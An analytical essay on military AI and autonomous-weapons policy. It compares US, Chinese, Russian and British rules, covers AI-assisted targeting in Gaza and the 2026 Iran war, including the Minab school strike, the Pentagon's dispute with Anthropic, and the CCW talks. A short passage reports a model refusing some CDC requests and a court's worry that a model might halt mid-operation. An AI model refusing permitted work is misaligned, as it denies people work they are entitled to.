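Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this review. A system that defends a base or a crewed ship against sudden attack is exempt if an operator supervises it and it fires only at objects such as missiles and drones. If it could also select people as targets, it would need the review. Defences for uncrewed vehicles on operations are exempt on similar terms, as are some weapons that use non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment.

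The largest exemption is for semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. The selected target can be a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but not all tanks of a given model. The UN expert group made nearly the same distinction in its 2026 characterisation.

The directive excludes some systems, including cyberweapons, mines and anything that is not a weapon. Decision-support software does not count as a weapon, so a program that recommends buildings to bomb needs no review under 3000.09. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The Harvard clinic complained that the process lacked transparency, although Congress has since required periodic reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

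The Pentagon still used the 2023 version of its directive to define "autonomous weapon systems" in October 2026, when Horowitz and Kahn discussed the term for the Council on Foreign Relations. People were already arguing about whether to rewrite the definition. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for updating the definitions but keeping the basic scheme. The Senate's draft defence bill contained dozens of pages of rules on the Pentagon's use of AI and autonomous weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on plans for a new command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed in October.

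### China's two categories

In a 2018 paper for the CCW talks, China listed five features of the weapons it wanted to discuss. Such a weapon would be lethal, operate without human intervention or control throughout its task, and be impossible to stop once started. It would kill regardless of conditions and targets, and it could learn by itself and develop abilities that people did not expect.

China said at the time that it would support a ban on using such weapons. If the ban covered only weapons with all five features, though, it would barely restrict armies, because few commanders want a weapon that they cannot stop and that attacks indiscriminately. The ban would allow a drone that hunted for tanks by itself but had an abort button.

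In 2022 China divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" categories. The unacceptable category kept most of the 2018 features. Acceptable weapons could be highly autonomous, but people had to keep control of them and be able to suspend them at any time, and the weapons had to be usable in line with the law of war. This is an improvement because it puts a condition on the weapons that armies actually want. But each state would judge its own weapons, and it isn't clear what "at any time" means for a drone whose radio link the enemy has jammed.

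China has published no counterpart to Directive 3000.09. Outsiders do not know who must approve an autonomous weapon before the People's Liberation Army receives it, which weapons are exempt, or whether anyone can waive the rules in an emergency. Strict internal rules may exist. The *PLA Daily*'s insistence on human commanders and the Norinco video of a system that left the order to fire to a person are consistent with such rules, but neither a newspaper's position nor a manufacturer's video establishes that they exist. The Central Military Commission could punish an officer who broke a secret rule, but no Chinese citizen could cite the rule.

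### Russia and existing law

Russia holds that the law of war already covers autonomous weapons and needs no additions. In a 2022 paper for the CCW talks, it rejected "meaningful human control" as a political idea with no basis in law. It also believes each state should decide how to control its own weapons.

Existing law requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, take precautions, and avoid harm to civilians that would be excessive compared with the military advantage. These rules apply whatever the weapon, so a commander who sends a drone to attack a crowded market is as guilty as one who shells it. Russia, China and Britain have also joined a 1977 treaty that obliges them to check whether each new weapon is lawful. The United States never ratified it but conducts similar reviews as a matter of policy.

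But the law does not specify how well a commander must understand what the software will do. Suppose a drone attacks a school bus because the bus looks like an army truck from above. The commander did not intend the attack and may not have known it could happen, so a prosecutor would struggle to prove a war crime. Directive 3000.09 reduces this problem by requiring tests and training before anyone uses the weapon. The 1977 treaty does not require states to publish their reviews, so nobody outside the Russian government can tell how thorough Russia's reviews are.

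The United States has also long preferred existing law to a new treaty. Its approach differs from Russia's mainly because it has added its own published procedure.

### Britain and "context-appropriate" involvement

In June 2022 the British Ministry of Defence set out a policy requiring "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The ministry chose not to require real-time human supervision, giving the example of a ship that might have to fire on incoming hypersonic missiles faster than its crew could react. Like "appropriate levels of human judgment", the phrase requires the armed forces to give humans some role but doesn't specify what it is.

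Britain has also said for years that it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. For a long time that statement relied on a definition much like China's. British military doctrine reserved the word "autonomous" for machines that could understand a commander's higher-level intent, which no weapon could do. In 2018 a House of Lords committee criticised the definition because it differed from those used by other governments. In 2023 another Lords committee asked the government to adopt an official definition that the armed forces could use in practice, but the government declined.

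A democratic government can also adopt a very narrow definition, as Britain did. British ministers had to defend theirs in public to legislators who disagreed, which Chinese officials have not had to do, but the parliamentary committees could not make the ministers change it.

Applied to three kinds of system, the four positions give roughly these results.

| | United States | China | Russia | Britain |
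|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone finishes an attack on a tank that its operator chose | No senior review | Probably "acceptable", but unclear once jamming prevents recall | Lawful if the attack is lawful | Depends on context |
| Drone searches a valley for any tank | Two senior reviews, or a waiver | "Acceptable" if people can suspend it | Lawful if the attack is lawful | Depends on context |
| Software recommends houses to bomb | Outside the directive | Outside both categories | Lawful if the attack is lawful | General principles on military AI |

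Software of the kind in the last row has played a part in far more known deaths than weapons that search for their own targets, so it deserves more attention than it usually gets.

### Drones that finish an attack alone

Pilots usually steer the small attack drones in Ukraine by watching video from an onboard camera. The video and the pilot's commands travel by radio. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies, so a drone often loses its link in the last few hundred metres, close to the vehicle or trench that the jammer protects, and then misses or crashes.

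Engineers on both sides responded with terminal guidance. While the picture is still clear, the pilot marks a target on the screen. A small computer on the drone records what the target looks like, tracks it from one video frame to the next and steers towards it after the link fails. In 2025 Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported that autonomous navigation had raised the success rate of Ukrainian drones from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. If those figures are right, an army that had used eight drones to destroy a truck might need only one or two. The figures draw heavily on Ukrainian sources with a stake in the technology, though a much smaller improvement would still be useful.

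In such an attack, a person chooses the target, and software handles the steering and identifies which part of the image is still the target. The pilot can take as long as the link and battery last, which may be minutes during the search but only seconds once a moving vehicle comes into view. After the link fails, nobody can call off the attack. If a civilian car then pulls in front of the targeted truck, the pilot won't see it, and the software may follow the car instead.

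Under the American directive, this drone is semi-autonomous because a person selected the target. But people have less control over it than that label implies, because they can no longer change their minds. A Ukrainian drone developer said in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) that an American strike on a school in Iran had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

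Autonomy is only one way to keep a drone working when its radio link is jammed. Both armies also fly drones that trail a long fibre-optic cable, which carries video and commands and cannot be jammed, so the pilot keeps control until impact. But the cable adds weight, limits range and can snag, so there is still demand for terminal guidance.

A drone that crosses a jammed area and then looks for something to attack would be autonomous by almost anyone's definition. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service said a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. In July 2026 Ukraine reported an AI-guided Russian strike. Both claims come from one side in the war. Ukraine collects the wreckage and so has better evidence than most outsiders, but it also wants its allies to send air defences and to stop Western chips from reaching Russia.

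Finding a camera, a powerful processor and no working radio in a drone's wreckage would strongly suggest that the drone could attack without a human operator. Investigators would still need the software and mission instructions, which may not survive the explosion, to determine whether a Russian officer had loaded a picture of one particular building before launch or told the drone to attack any vehicle on a certain road. The term "AI-guided" could describe either.

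The missing records also make it harder to hold anyone accountable. The International Criminal Court can investigate crimes on Ukrainian territory, and in 2023 it issued a warrant for President Putin over the deportation of children. To charge a drone unit, a prosecutor would have to find out who had set its targets, and Russian courts and newspapers will not help. Ukrainian journalists and courts have more freedom to examine their own army, but wartime secrecy also limits what they can learn about its weapons.

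### Lists of people in Gaza

Israel's best-known targeting programs only make recommendations. Most of what the public knows about them comes from two investigations by the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, and later summaries mostly repeat these. The first, in November 2023, described the Gospel, which recommends buildings to target. The second, in April 2024, relied on six unnamed intelligence officers and described Lavender, which recommends people to target.

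According to those officers, Lavender found patterns in data about known militants and then scored residents of Gaza on how closely they matched those patterns. The army chose the score above which a person became a potential target. Early in the war, the list of potential targets reached as many as 37,000 people. Officers had checked a sample and found that about 90 percent of the people in it belonged to armed groups. If the same rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it did not belong to armed groups.

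Officers then made a 20-second check that the target was male, which they relied on because the armed groups had no women in those roles. Another program signalled when the man had gone home, and the air force often bombed the house with his family inside. The officers said that commanders allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

The people who chose the score and the permitted number of civilian deaths therefore probably had the most influence over who died. They made those decisions once, for thousands of attacks. The officer had formal authority over each case, but little information and only 20 seconds to use it.

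The Israeli army has confirmed only part of this. It acknowledged that its analysts use software to help find targets, but it described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources and denied using AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It also said analysts examine each target independently. The number of names, the error rate and the 20 seconds come only from the officers' testimony. The six officers' agreement on the details is fairly good evidence, but they may not have seen how other units worked.

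Several institutions could hold someone to account. Israeli military prosecutors can investigate strikes, the Supreme Court can hear petitions, and the press broke the story despite military censorship. In November 2024, the International Criminal Court issued warrants for Prime Minister Netanyahu and Yoav Gallant, the former defence minister. The warrants mainly concern the alleged starvation of civilians, and Israel disputes the court's jurisdiction. A prosecutor who took up Lavender could not rely on the rules on autonomous weapons, because a person approved every strike.

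### Maven in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. For Operation Epic Fury, the American part of the campaign, planners relied on the Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir makes. It combines information from satellites, drones, intelligence reports and other sources on one screen. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, was already feeding it from 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

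The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) gives the fullest early account of what Maven did. The software suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, and AI tools assessed the results after each strike. Officials also told Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, that Maven helped choose the weapons. Maven was used alongside Anthropic's model Claude, and the Post's sources said the combination had cut planning from weeks to nearly real time. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reported that Claude did not directly create targets but helped to identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

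American procedure requires people to nominate each target, lawyers to review it and a commander, usually a three-star officer, to approve it. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said during the war that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". No public evidence contradicts that. But CENTCOM had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article in Foreign Policy In Focus that cites Reuters, puts the total at 13,500 strikes, almost all with Maven's support.

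More than 1,000 of those targets were struck in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. This pace does not show how long an officer had for each target, because many people worked at once and planners had prepared much of the list beforehand. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes the software as cutting planning from hours or days to minutes. The Pentagon has not published how long anyone spent checking a particular target.

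Palantir representatives told Rozouvan (*Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*) that parts of Maven can run automatically to the point where a person approves a target and the system connects the sensor to the weapon that will fire. In trials, a soldier approved targets on a phone or tablet. If an army used Maven this way, it would be hard to keep treating the software as separate from the weapon.

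Supporters expect such software to make strikes more accurate as well as faster. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early American experiments with AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that they had reduced harm to civilians. Harm increased when the software arrived, though this does not prove that the software caused the increase. After the war began, Air Force Times recalled an Air Force targeting program that was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions while rating its confidence at 90 percent. A general said the program had been trained on the wrong data.

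### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. Iranian state media reported at least 175 dead.

The building had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite pictures the Post examined show that a wall had separated it from the base since 2015 and that it had its own entrances by early 2016. A play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. One of the Post's sources said the Americans had identified the building as a factory and approved it as a target.

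Eight munitions experts said video showed a Tomahawk hitting a building near the school. Neither Iran nor Israel has that missile, but President Trump suggested that Iran might have been responsible. By 11 March, a preliminary American inquiry had found the United States at fault. The New York Times first reported the finding, and officials confirmed it to the Post.

A Tomahawk flies to coordinates that people have approved, so none of the safeguards for autonomous weapons, including those in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, would have prevented this strike on the school.

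### People, databases and software

Early reports disagreed about whether the software was to blame. Semafor's sources blamed people, saying that human reviewers had old information and, without comparing new satellite pictures with earlier ones, had little reason to doubt that the area was military. A former senior defence official cautioned in the Post against assuming that Maven was involved, saying that the United States had planned for a war with Iran for decades and that the building was probably already on a target list.

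The most detailed account of the Pentagon's review is a Bloomberg investigation from September, which cited officials who took part. Erfan (2026) summarises the investigation in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, published in an openly partisan newsletter. The headline goes further than the findings, since the officials in Erfan's summary blamed old intelligence, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI together.

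One analyst had noticed the changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main target database. Senator Tim Kaine (2026) complained to Hegseth in a July letter that the military had kept revalidating the school as a legitimate target. Some CENTCOM staff reportedly expected Maven to detect that the information was out of date, but it did not. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike.

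Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The warnings appeared in the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. This seems to contradict the claim that Maven raised no alarm, but both could be true if the warnings were in a different program, or if they flagged only the age of the file and not a problem with this building.

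The evidence best fits a human error that software carried forward. People put the building in the database and failed to take it out. Maven then treated the database as reliable. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site. A commander presumably approved it, although the Pentagon has not identified who. Retired general David Petraeus, who was not involved, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision.

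Even if the software did not make the original mistake, the way the military used it may still have been at fault. If reviewers trust that the program has checked a file, and the program was designed on the assumption that a person has, nobody checks it. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the Pentagon's first AI targeting project, told the Post that a faster war needs checks to catch mistakes before they kill civilians. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reported that there were fewer such checks than before because the Pentagon had dismantled its civilian protection programme in 2025. CENTCOM's team for assessing civilian casualties had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the Minab site.

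The shortage of time was also partly a choice. A ship's crew must respond to an incoming missile immediately, but the United States decided when this war would begin. If comparing old and new satellite pictures takes half an hour per target, a hundred analysts could have checked the first thousand targets in five hours. But according to Bloomberg's sources, the order for a very large opening attack came only in the last days of February, so the planners may not have felt free to ask for that time.

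The military has responded with more software. CENTCOM tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a September news item. Palantir also added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies. Software can compare satellite pictures well, and such a comparison might have saved the school. But the new checks could also worsen automation bias if officers come to assume that any target without a warning is safe to approve.

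### Who has answered for the strike

In May, Cooper told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In early July, the Associated Press (2026) found that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released any findings, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit. Kaine asked for a release date and set a deadline of 14 August. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress demanded information about AI's role in choosing targets. Officials told Bloomberg that the report had been almost finished for months. It was still unpublished in late October.

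A UN fact-finding mission published its own conclusions in September. According to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, the mission thought the United States had aimed at the school building rather than hitting it by accident while attacking the base next door. That does not mean the Americans knew it was a school. The crime for which the mission found "reasonable grounds" was an indiscriminate attack, which can include failing to check the target properly. The mission is not a court and cannot punish anyone. In the same report, it accused Tehran of crimes against humanity (Associated Press, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*).

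The public knows far more about Minab than about any comparable Russian or Chinese mistake, because American officials leaked details, reporters checked satellite pictures and senators asked questions. That information seems to have led to changes in the software and procedures, but the government has not yet published its findings or named the officer who approved the target.

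## Whether rivalry has loosened controls

Comparing countries mixes the effect of rivalry with the effects of everything else that differs between them. Following one country over time avoids some of that problem, because its constitution stays the same while its rivals, wars and leaders change. The United States is the easiest to follow because it publishes the most. If competition with China loosens control, American rules should have loosened as the competition intensified, and officials should have cited China as a reason.

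In January 2023, when the rivalry was already strong, the Pentagon revised Directive 3000.09 and kept its reviews of autonomous weapons by senior officials. That August Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defense secretary, announced a plan to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years, which she said would help overcome China's advantage in ships, missiles and people. The directive stayed in force after her announcement.

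### The January 2026 strategy

The tone had changed three years later, when Pete Hegseth set out an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. In it, he told senior officials and commanders on 9 January that military AI would be a race and that "speed wins". In the terms of the race models, he was choosing speed over caution when he ranked moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that do not fully do what people intend.

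Hegseth listed testing and certification among the "blockers" for officials to remove, along with slow contracting and hiring. A new board would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not in a statute. Troops were to get the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release, which leaves little time to learn how a new model behaves when it helps to plan strikes. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth as saying "we are blowing up these barriers" and calling them "operational risks".

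Directive 3000.09 is Pentagon policy, not a statute, so the board could perhaps waive parts of it, although Hegseth's memo does not mention the directive. The memo is much better evidence of what Hegseth wanted than of how many tests officials later skipped. Part of the memo might even improve technical control. Hegseth wanted units to try AI systems in the field and report back within days, which could reveal faults that a laboratory test would miss.

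Hegseth wrote about "adversaries" and an "AI arms race" but never named China. He also wrote that rapid progress by American companies was fuelling the race, so commerce is part of the official explanation. Defense One (2026) noted that people generally saw the strategy's rules on data sharing and open system designs as good for startups.

### The dispute with Anthropic

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) is the fullest record of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use had always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses instead.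 Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. American law does not ban autonomous weapons, so the Pentagon's wording would have allowed them.

Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He accepted that military decisions belonged to the Pentagon and offered to help it move to another supplier.

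Hegseth answered that no supplier should hold a veto over lawful operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, gave examples in a podcast described in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. They included the United States having 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, and a laser shooting down drones over a base where soldiers are asleep. Michael said Anthropic offered an exception for each case he raised, but that he could not predict every use over the next 20 years.

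Michael had a point about exceptions, since by his account the Pentagon would have had to call Anthropic in real time to get one, which nobody can do in 90 seconds. But both of his examples are defences against missiles and drones, where autonomy is least controversial. Under Directive 3000.09, a supervised laser that fires only at drones would not need the senior review. Neither example is much evidence that a language model should choose which people to attack.

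On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it essential to national security and compel it to cooperate, or declare it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. In early March the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws.

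Courts have split over the two designations. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the first, ruling that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

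The judges also seem to disagree about the danger. The appeals court's majority worried that an "overly constrained" model might shut down mid-operation. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon has it. Both could be right, because a model's training may lead it to refuse a task without anyone at the company intervening. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic then worked to fix the problem. But the Pentagon can test for refusals before it relies on a model, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing in the government's record explaining why such tests would be insufficient.

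China was at most a supporting reason for the ban. SecurityWeek's reporter linked Michael's complaint to competition with rivals like China, and the missile in his example was Chinese. But Trump and Hegseth said the ban was a response to a company that wanted to dictate to the armed forces. In the passages Lin quotes from the memo justifying the designation, Michael complained about Anthropic's terms and its hostility in the press, and did not mention China.

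The two restrictions were contractual promises that Anthropic could not have enforced, because it could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. Their loss therefore changed less in practice than the publicity suggested, but they were among the few limits that the Pentagon could not waive by itself. Google, OpenAI and xAI had all accepted the "lawful use" terms by March, according to Michael.

### A new command and a draft law

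On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Xinhua reported in *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026) that the command is meant to "scale autonomous and robotic capabilities" and is expected to change how the Pentagon buys, tests and deploys drones. The Pentagon had asked for $74 billion for drones and defences against them. Two weeks after the announcement, Hegseth said each of the armed services would set up its own component of the command, according to Myers and Tucker (2026) in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

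The new command could tighten or loosen control. One officer responsible for autonomous weapons across the services might enforce common standards and would be easier to blame for a failure. But if Hegseth judges that officer by how many drones reach the troops, testing will probably suffer. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) describes the aim as fixing a buying process that has fallen behind the technology. Xinhua, a Chinese state news agency, reported no mention of China in the announcement, though a short news item could easily have left one out.

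The Senate was meanwhile moving towards stricter rules. In their Council on Foreign Relations article, Horowitz and Kahn attribute the dozens of pages on AI and autonomy in the Senate's draft defence bill to alarm in Congress after frontier AI companies issued new safety warnings. They think much of the draft regulates details and rests on a misunderstanding of the technology. The bill was still a draft in October. If such limits became law, the board that Hegseth created could not waive them, because its authority does not cover statutory requirements. Senators were considering these rules in the same year that Hegseth declared a race, so rivalry did not push the whole government in one direction.

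### Control over companies

*The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* (Johansen and Kruck, 2025) offers a theory that fits the Anthropic dispute well, although its evidence ends in the early 2020s. Governments depend on private experts for military AI. Experts who are left alone innovate faster, but they may build the wrong things or sell them to a rival. Close supervision reduces those risks, but the government then loses some of the benefit of the experts' skill.

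Johansen and Kruck argue that fast technological change leads governments to leave companies alone, while strong geopolitical competition leads them to take charge. Johansen and Kruck match each of the four combinations of these pressures to a period of American policy on autonomous weapons.

| Period | Technological change | Competition with China | How the government dealt with companies |
|---|---|---|---|
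| 1990s | Moderate | Moderate | Built up expertise together with them |
| 2000s to mid-2010s | Strong | Moderate | Left them mostly to voluntary rules |
| Mid to late 2010s | Moderate | Strong | Tried to build its own expertise |
| Early 2020s | Strong | Strong | Imposed binding rules and penalties |

They measure competition partly by military spending. The United States outspent China by about 13 to 1 in the 1990s, 7 to 1 in 2010 and 3.7 to 1 in 2015. Their periods do not always match the dates of the policies they discuss. For example, they discuss Directive 3000.09 under the mid to late 2010s, but the Pentagon first issued it in 2012.

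Both pressures were strong in 2026, so the theory predicts binding rules for companies and penalties for breaking them. Hegseth ordered a standard clause for every AI contract and punished Anthropic for refusing it. The predicted drawback also appeared. Hegseth had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" in February, and in April, weeks after the ban, White House officials were discussing Anthropic's new Mythos model with Amodei.

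However, control over companies is different from control over weapons. The Pentagon increased its control over its suppliers by making them give up limits on what their software could do. By the definitions used so far, this strengthened command control, because no outsider could object to an order, but it also removed a small outside check on the use of force. A model with a single variable for "safety" cannot represent both changes.

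### War, commerce and a change of government

The United States attacked Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's order against Anthropic. The war began too late to explain the January strategy, unless planning for it had already influenced Hegseth, but it helped the Pentagon in court. In April the appeals judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered it, partly because they did not want to manage how the military obtained AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

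War and rivalry are also hard to separate. Kempkey and colleagues think smaller wars are likely to speed up military competition, because they show every army what the new weapons can do. Chinese officers presumably studied the American strikes on a thousand targets on the first day of the war in Iran. If they respond by automating more, that war will have intensified the rivalry between the United States and China, even though it had little to do with China.

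Commercial interests mattered in at least two ways. First, Anthropic's competitors wanted the Pentagon's business and accepted its terms, which made the threat to replace Anthropic believable. Second, some people who sell to the Pentagon also advise it. Xinhua reports that Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey will help lead a Pentagon study of future warfare. Musk's xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms, and Luckey co-founded Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons.

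A change of government fits the timing better than rivalry does. Competition with China was intense in both 2023 and 2026, but the administration and its attitude to testing and restrictions had changed between those years. In 2025 the Pentagon also dismantled its programme for protecting civilians. Yet a new president was not enough by itself, since the Pentagon signed its agreement with Anthropic six months into Trump's term with both restrictions in place. Michael took over the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025 and then began to question the company's terms, so the change in attitude may have depended a good deal on one official.

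None of this rules out rivalry as a cause. Officials who want looser rules can win an argument more easily when their colleagues fear China, even if nobody records that fear as a reason.

### What can be seen of China

Outsiders have not seen a Chinese equivalent of Hegseth's memo. Public evidence from China's papers for the CCW talks and from the *PLA Daily* suggests more emphasis on human control as the rivalry grew. Meanwhile, the PLA kept asking suppliers for more AI to support command and targeting.

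The public record does not establish that rivalry loosened control in America and tightened it in China, because Chinese decisions are harder to see. Hegseth's memo is public, while a Chinese order to cut testing would almost certainly be secret. Outsiders would also be unlikely to hear of a Chinese company that refused to give the army unrestricted use of its model. Such a company would have little chance of beating its defence ministry in court, as Anthropic beat the Pentagon in August.

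### Locks on nuclear weapons

The United States tightened control over its nuclear weapons in the middle of the Cold War. To deter a Soviet invasion, it had stationed nuclear bombs at allied air bases in Europe. Members of Congress who toured the bases in 1960 learned that sometimes only one American sentry stood between a bomb and an allied pilot. In June 1962, four months before the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy ordered permissive action links, the coded locks described earlier, for nuclear weapons sent to NATO forces.

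Rivalry helped to produce this safeguard, because it had put the bombs close to the front and partly in other countries' hands. The locks also caused little delay as long as the codes arrived in time. But American missile submarines carried no such locks during the Cold War, because a crew that had lost contact with Washington might not have received the codes and so might have been unable to retaliate.

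An army could do the same with autonomous weapons, for example by making each drone useless until it receives a signed code from headquarters. Requiring a code would protect a government from theft and mutiny, and a rival's strength is no reason to omit it. But it would not make the drone better at telling a school bus from a truck. The tests that would improve this take weeks or months, and Hegseth listed them as blockers.

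### A company that waited

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. In the same essay he insisted that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, which shows that a developer can believe it is in a race and still slow down.

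Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. That estimate is plausible because Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research and its competitors are not waiting. The delay is still a significant sacrifice for Anthropic because, according to Amodei, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

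A joint delay would do more, but companies that arrange one may break the law. In September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, arguing that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said safety work need not wait for one. Antitrust law protects customers from companies that agree to hold back a product, and to a subscriber a slowdown looks much like that. The courts could therefore make it harder for companies to stop racing, although this debate usually treats them as a check on reckless governments. A government with the power to order every laboratory to pause would avoid the antitrust problem.

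### How well the race models did

The models predict that people who think they are in a close race will accept more risk. Hegseth's strategy is direct documentary evidence of this, since he compared the two risks and chose speed. He also listed testing among the obstacles, which counts against the hope that armies in a race would keep testing their weapons properly because they want them to work.

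The models do less well on timing and causes. They would predict looser rules in 2023, when Hicks openly named China as the competitor, but the rules held. Hegseth didn't name China in 2026 when he told officials to treat the rules as obstacles. The models also don't explain why a supplier's terms were acceptable in July 2025 but intolerable by that winter. Rivalry seems to have made looser control easier to justify, while particular officials decided whether to loosen it.

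A change of president could provide a better test. If a new administration faces the same rivalry with China and restores the testing requirements, the people in charge will look like the main cause. If it keeps Hegseth's board and its waivers, the case that rivalry loosened the controls will be much stronger.

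## Whether rivals can agree on limits

Two rivals that would both rather be careful can try to agree on limits. Governments had two chances to do so in one week of November 2026. In Geneva, the parties to the CCW held their Seventh Review Conference, where they could have started negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi met at a summit of Asian and Pacific countries and talked about keeping people in charge of AI.

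### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Before the Geneva conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating rules for machines that can kill without human control, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They wanted a protocol, a binding treaty attached to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The convention already has five protocols, each on a particular kind of weapon. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had asked governments to launch negotiations by the end of 2026.

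The conference opened on 16 November, and Russia objected to the agenda. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union. Delegates carried on informally to get around Russia's veto. The United States then proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

Most governments wanted more than that. By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist. Some of the states that were only "open" to it may have been lukewarm, but the CCW decides by consensus, so Russia could have blocked an instrument even if 127 governments had strongly supported it.

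*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the final days. Løvold's newsletter is published by Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty. Delegates did much of the bargaining behind closed doors, so the account of who objected to what is partly hearsay. The wording changed roughly as follows.

| When | What states would do |
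|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a protocol, or perhaps an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly spelling out existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument by consensus, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
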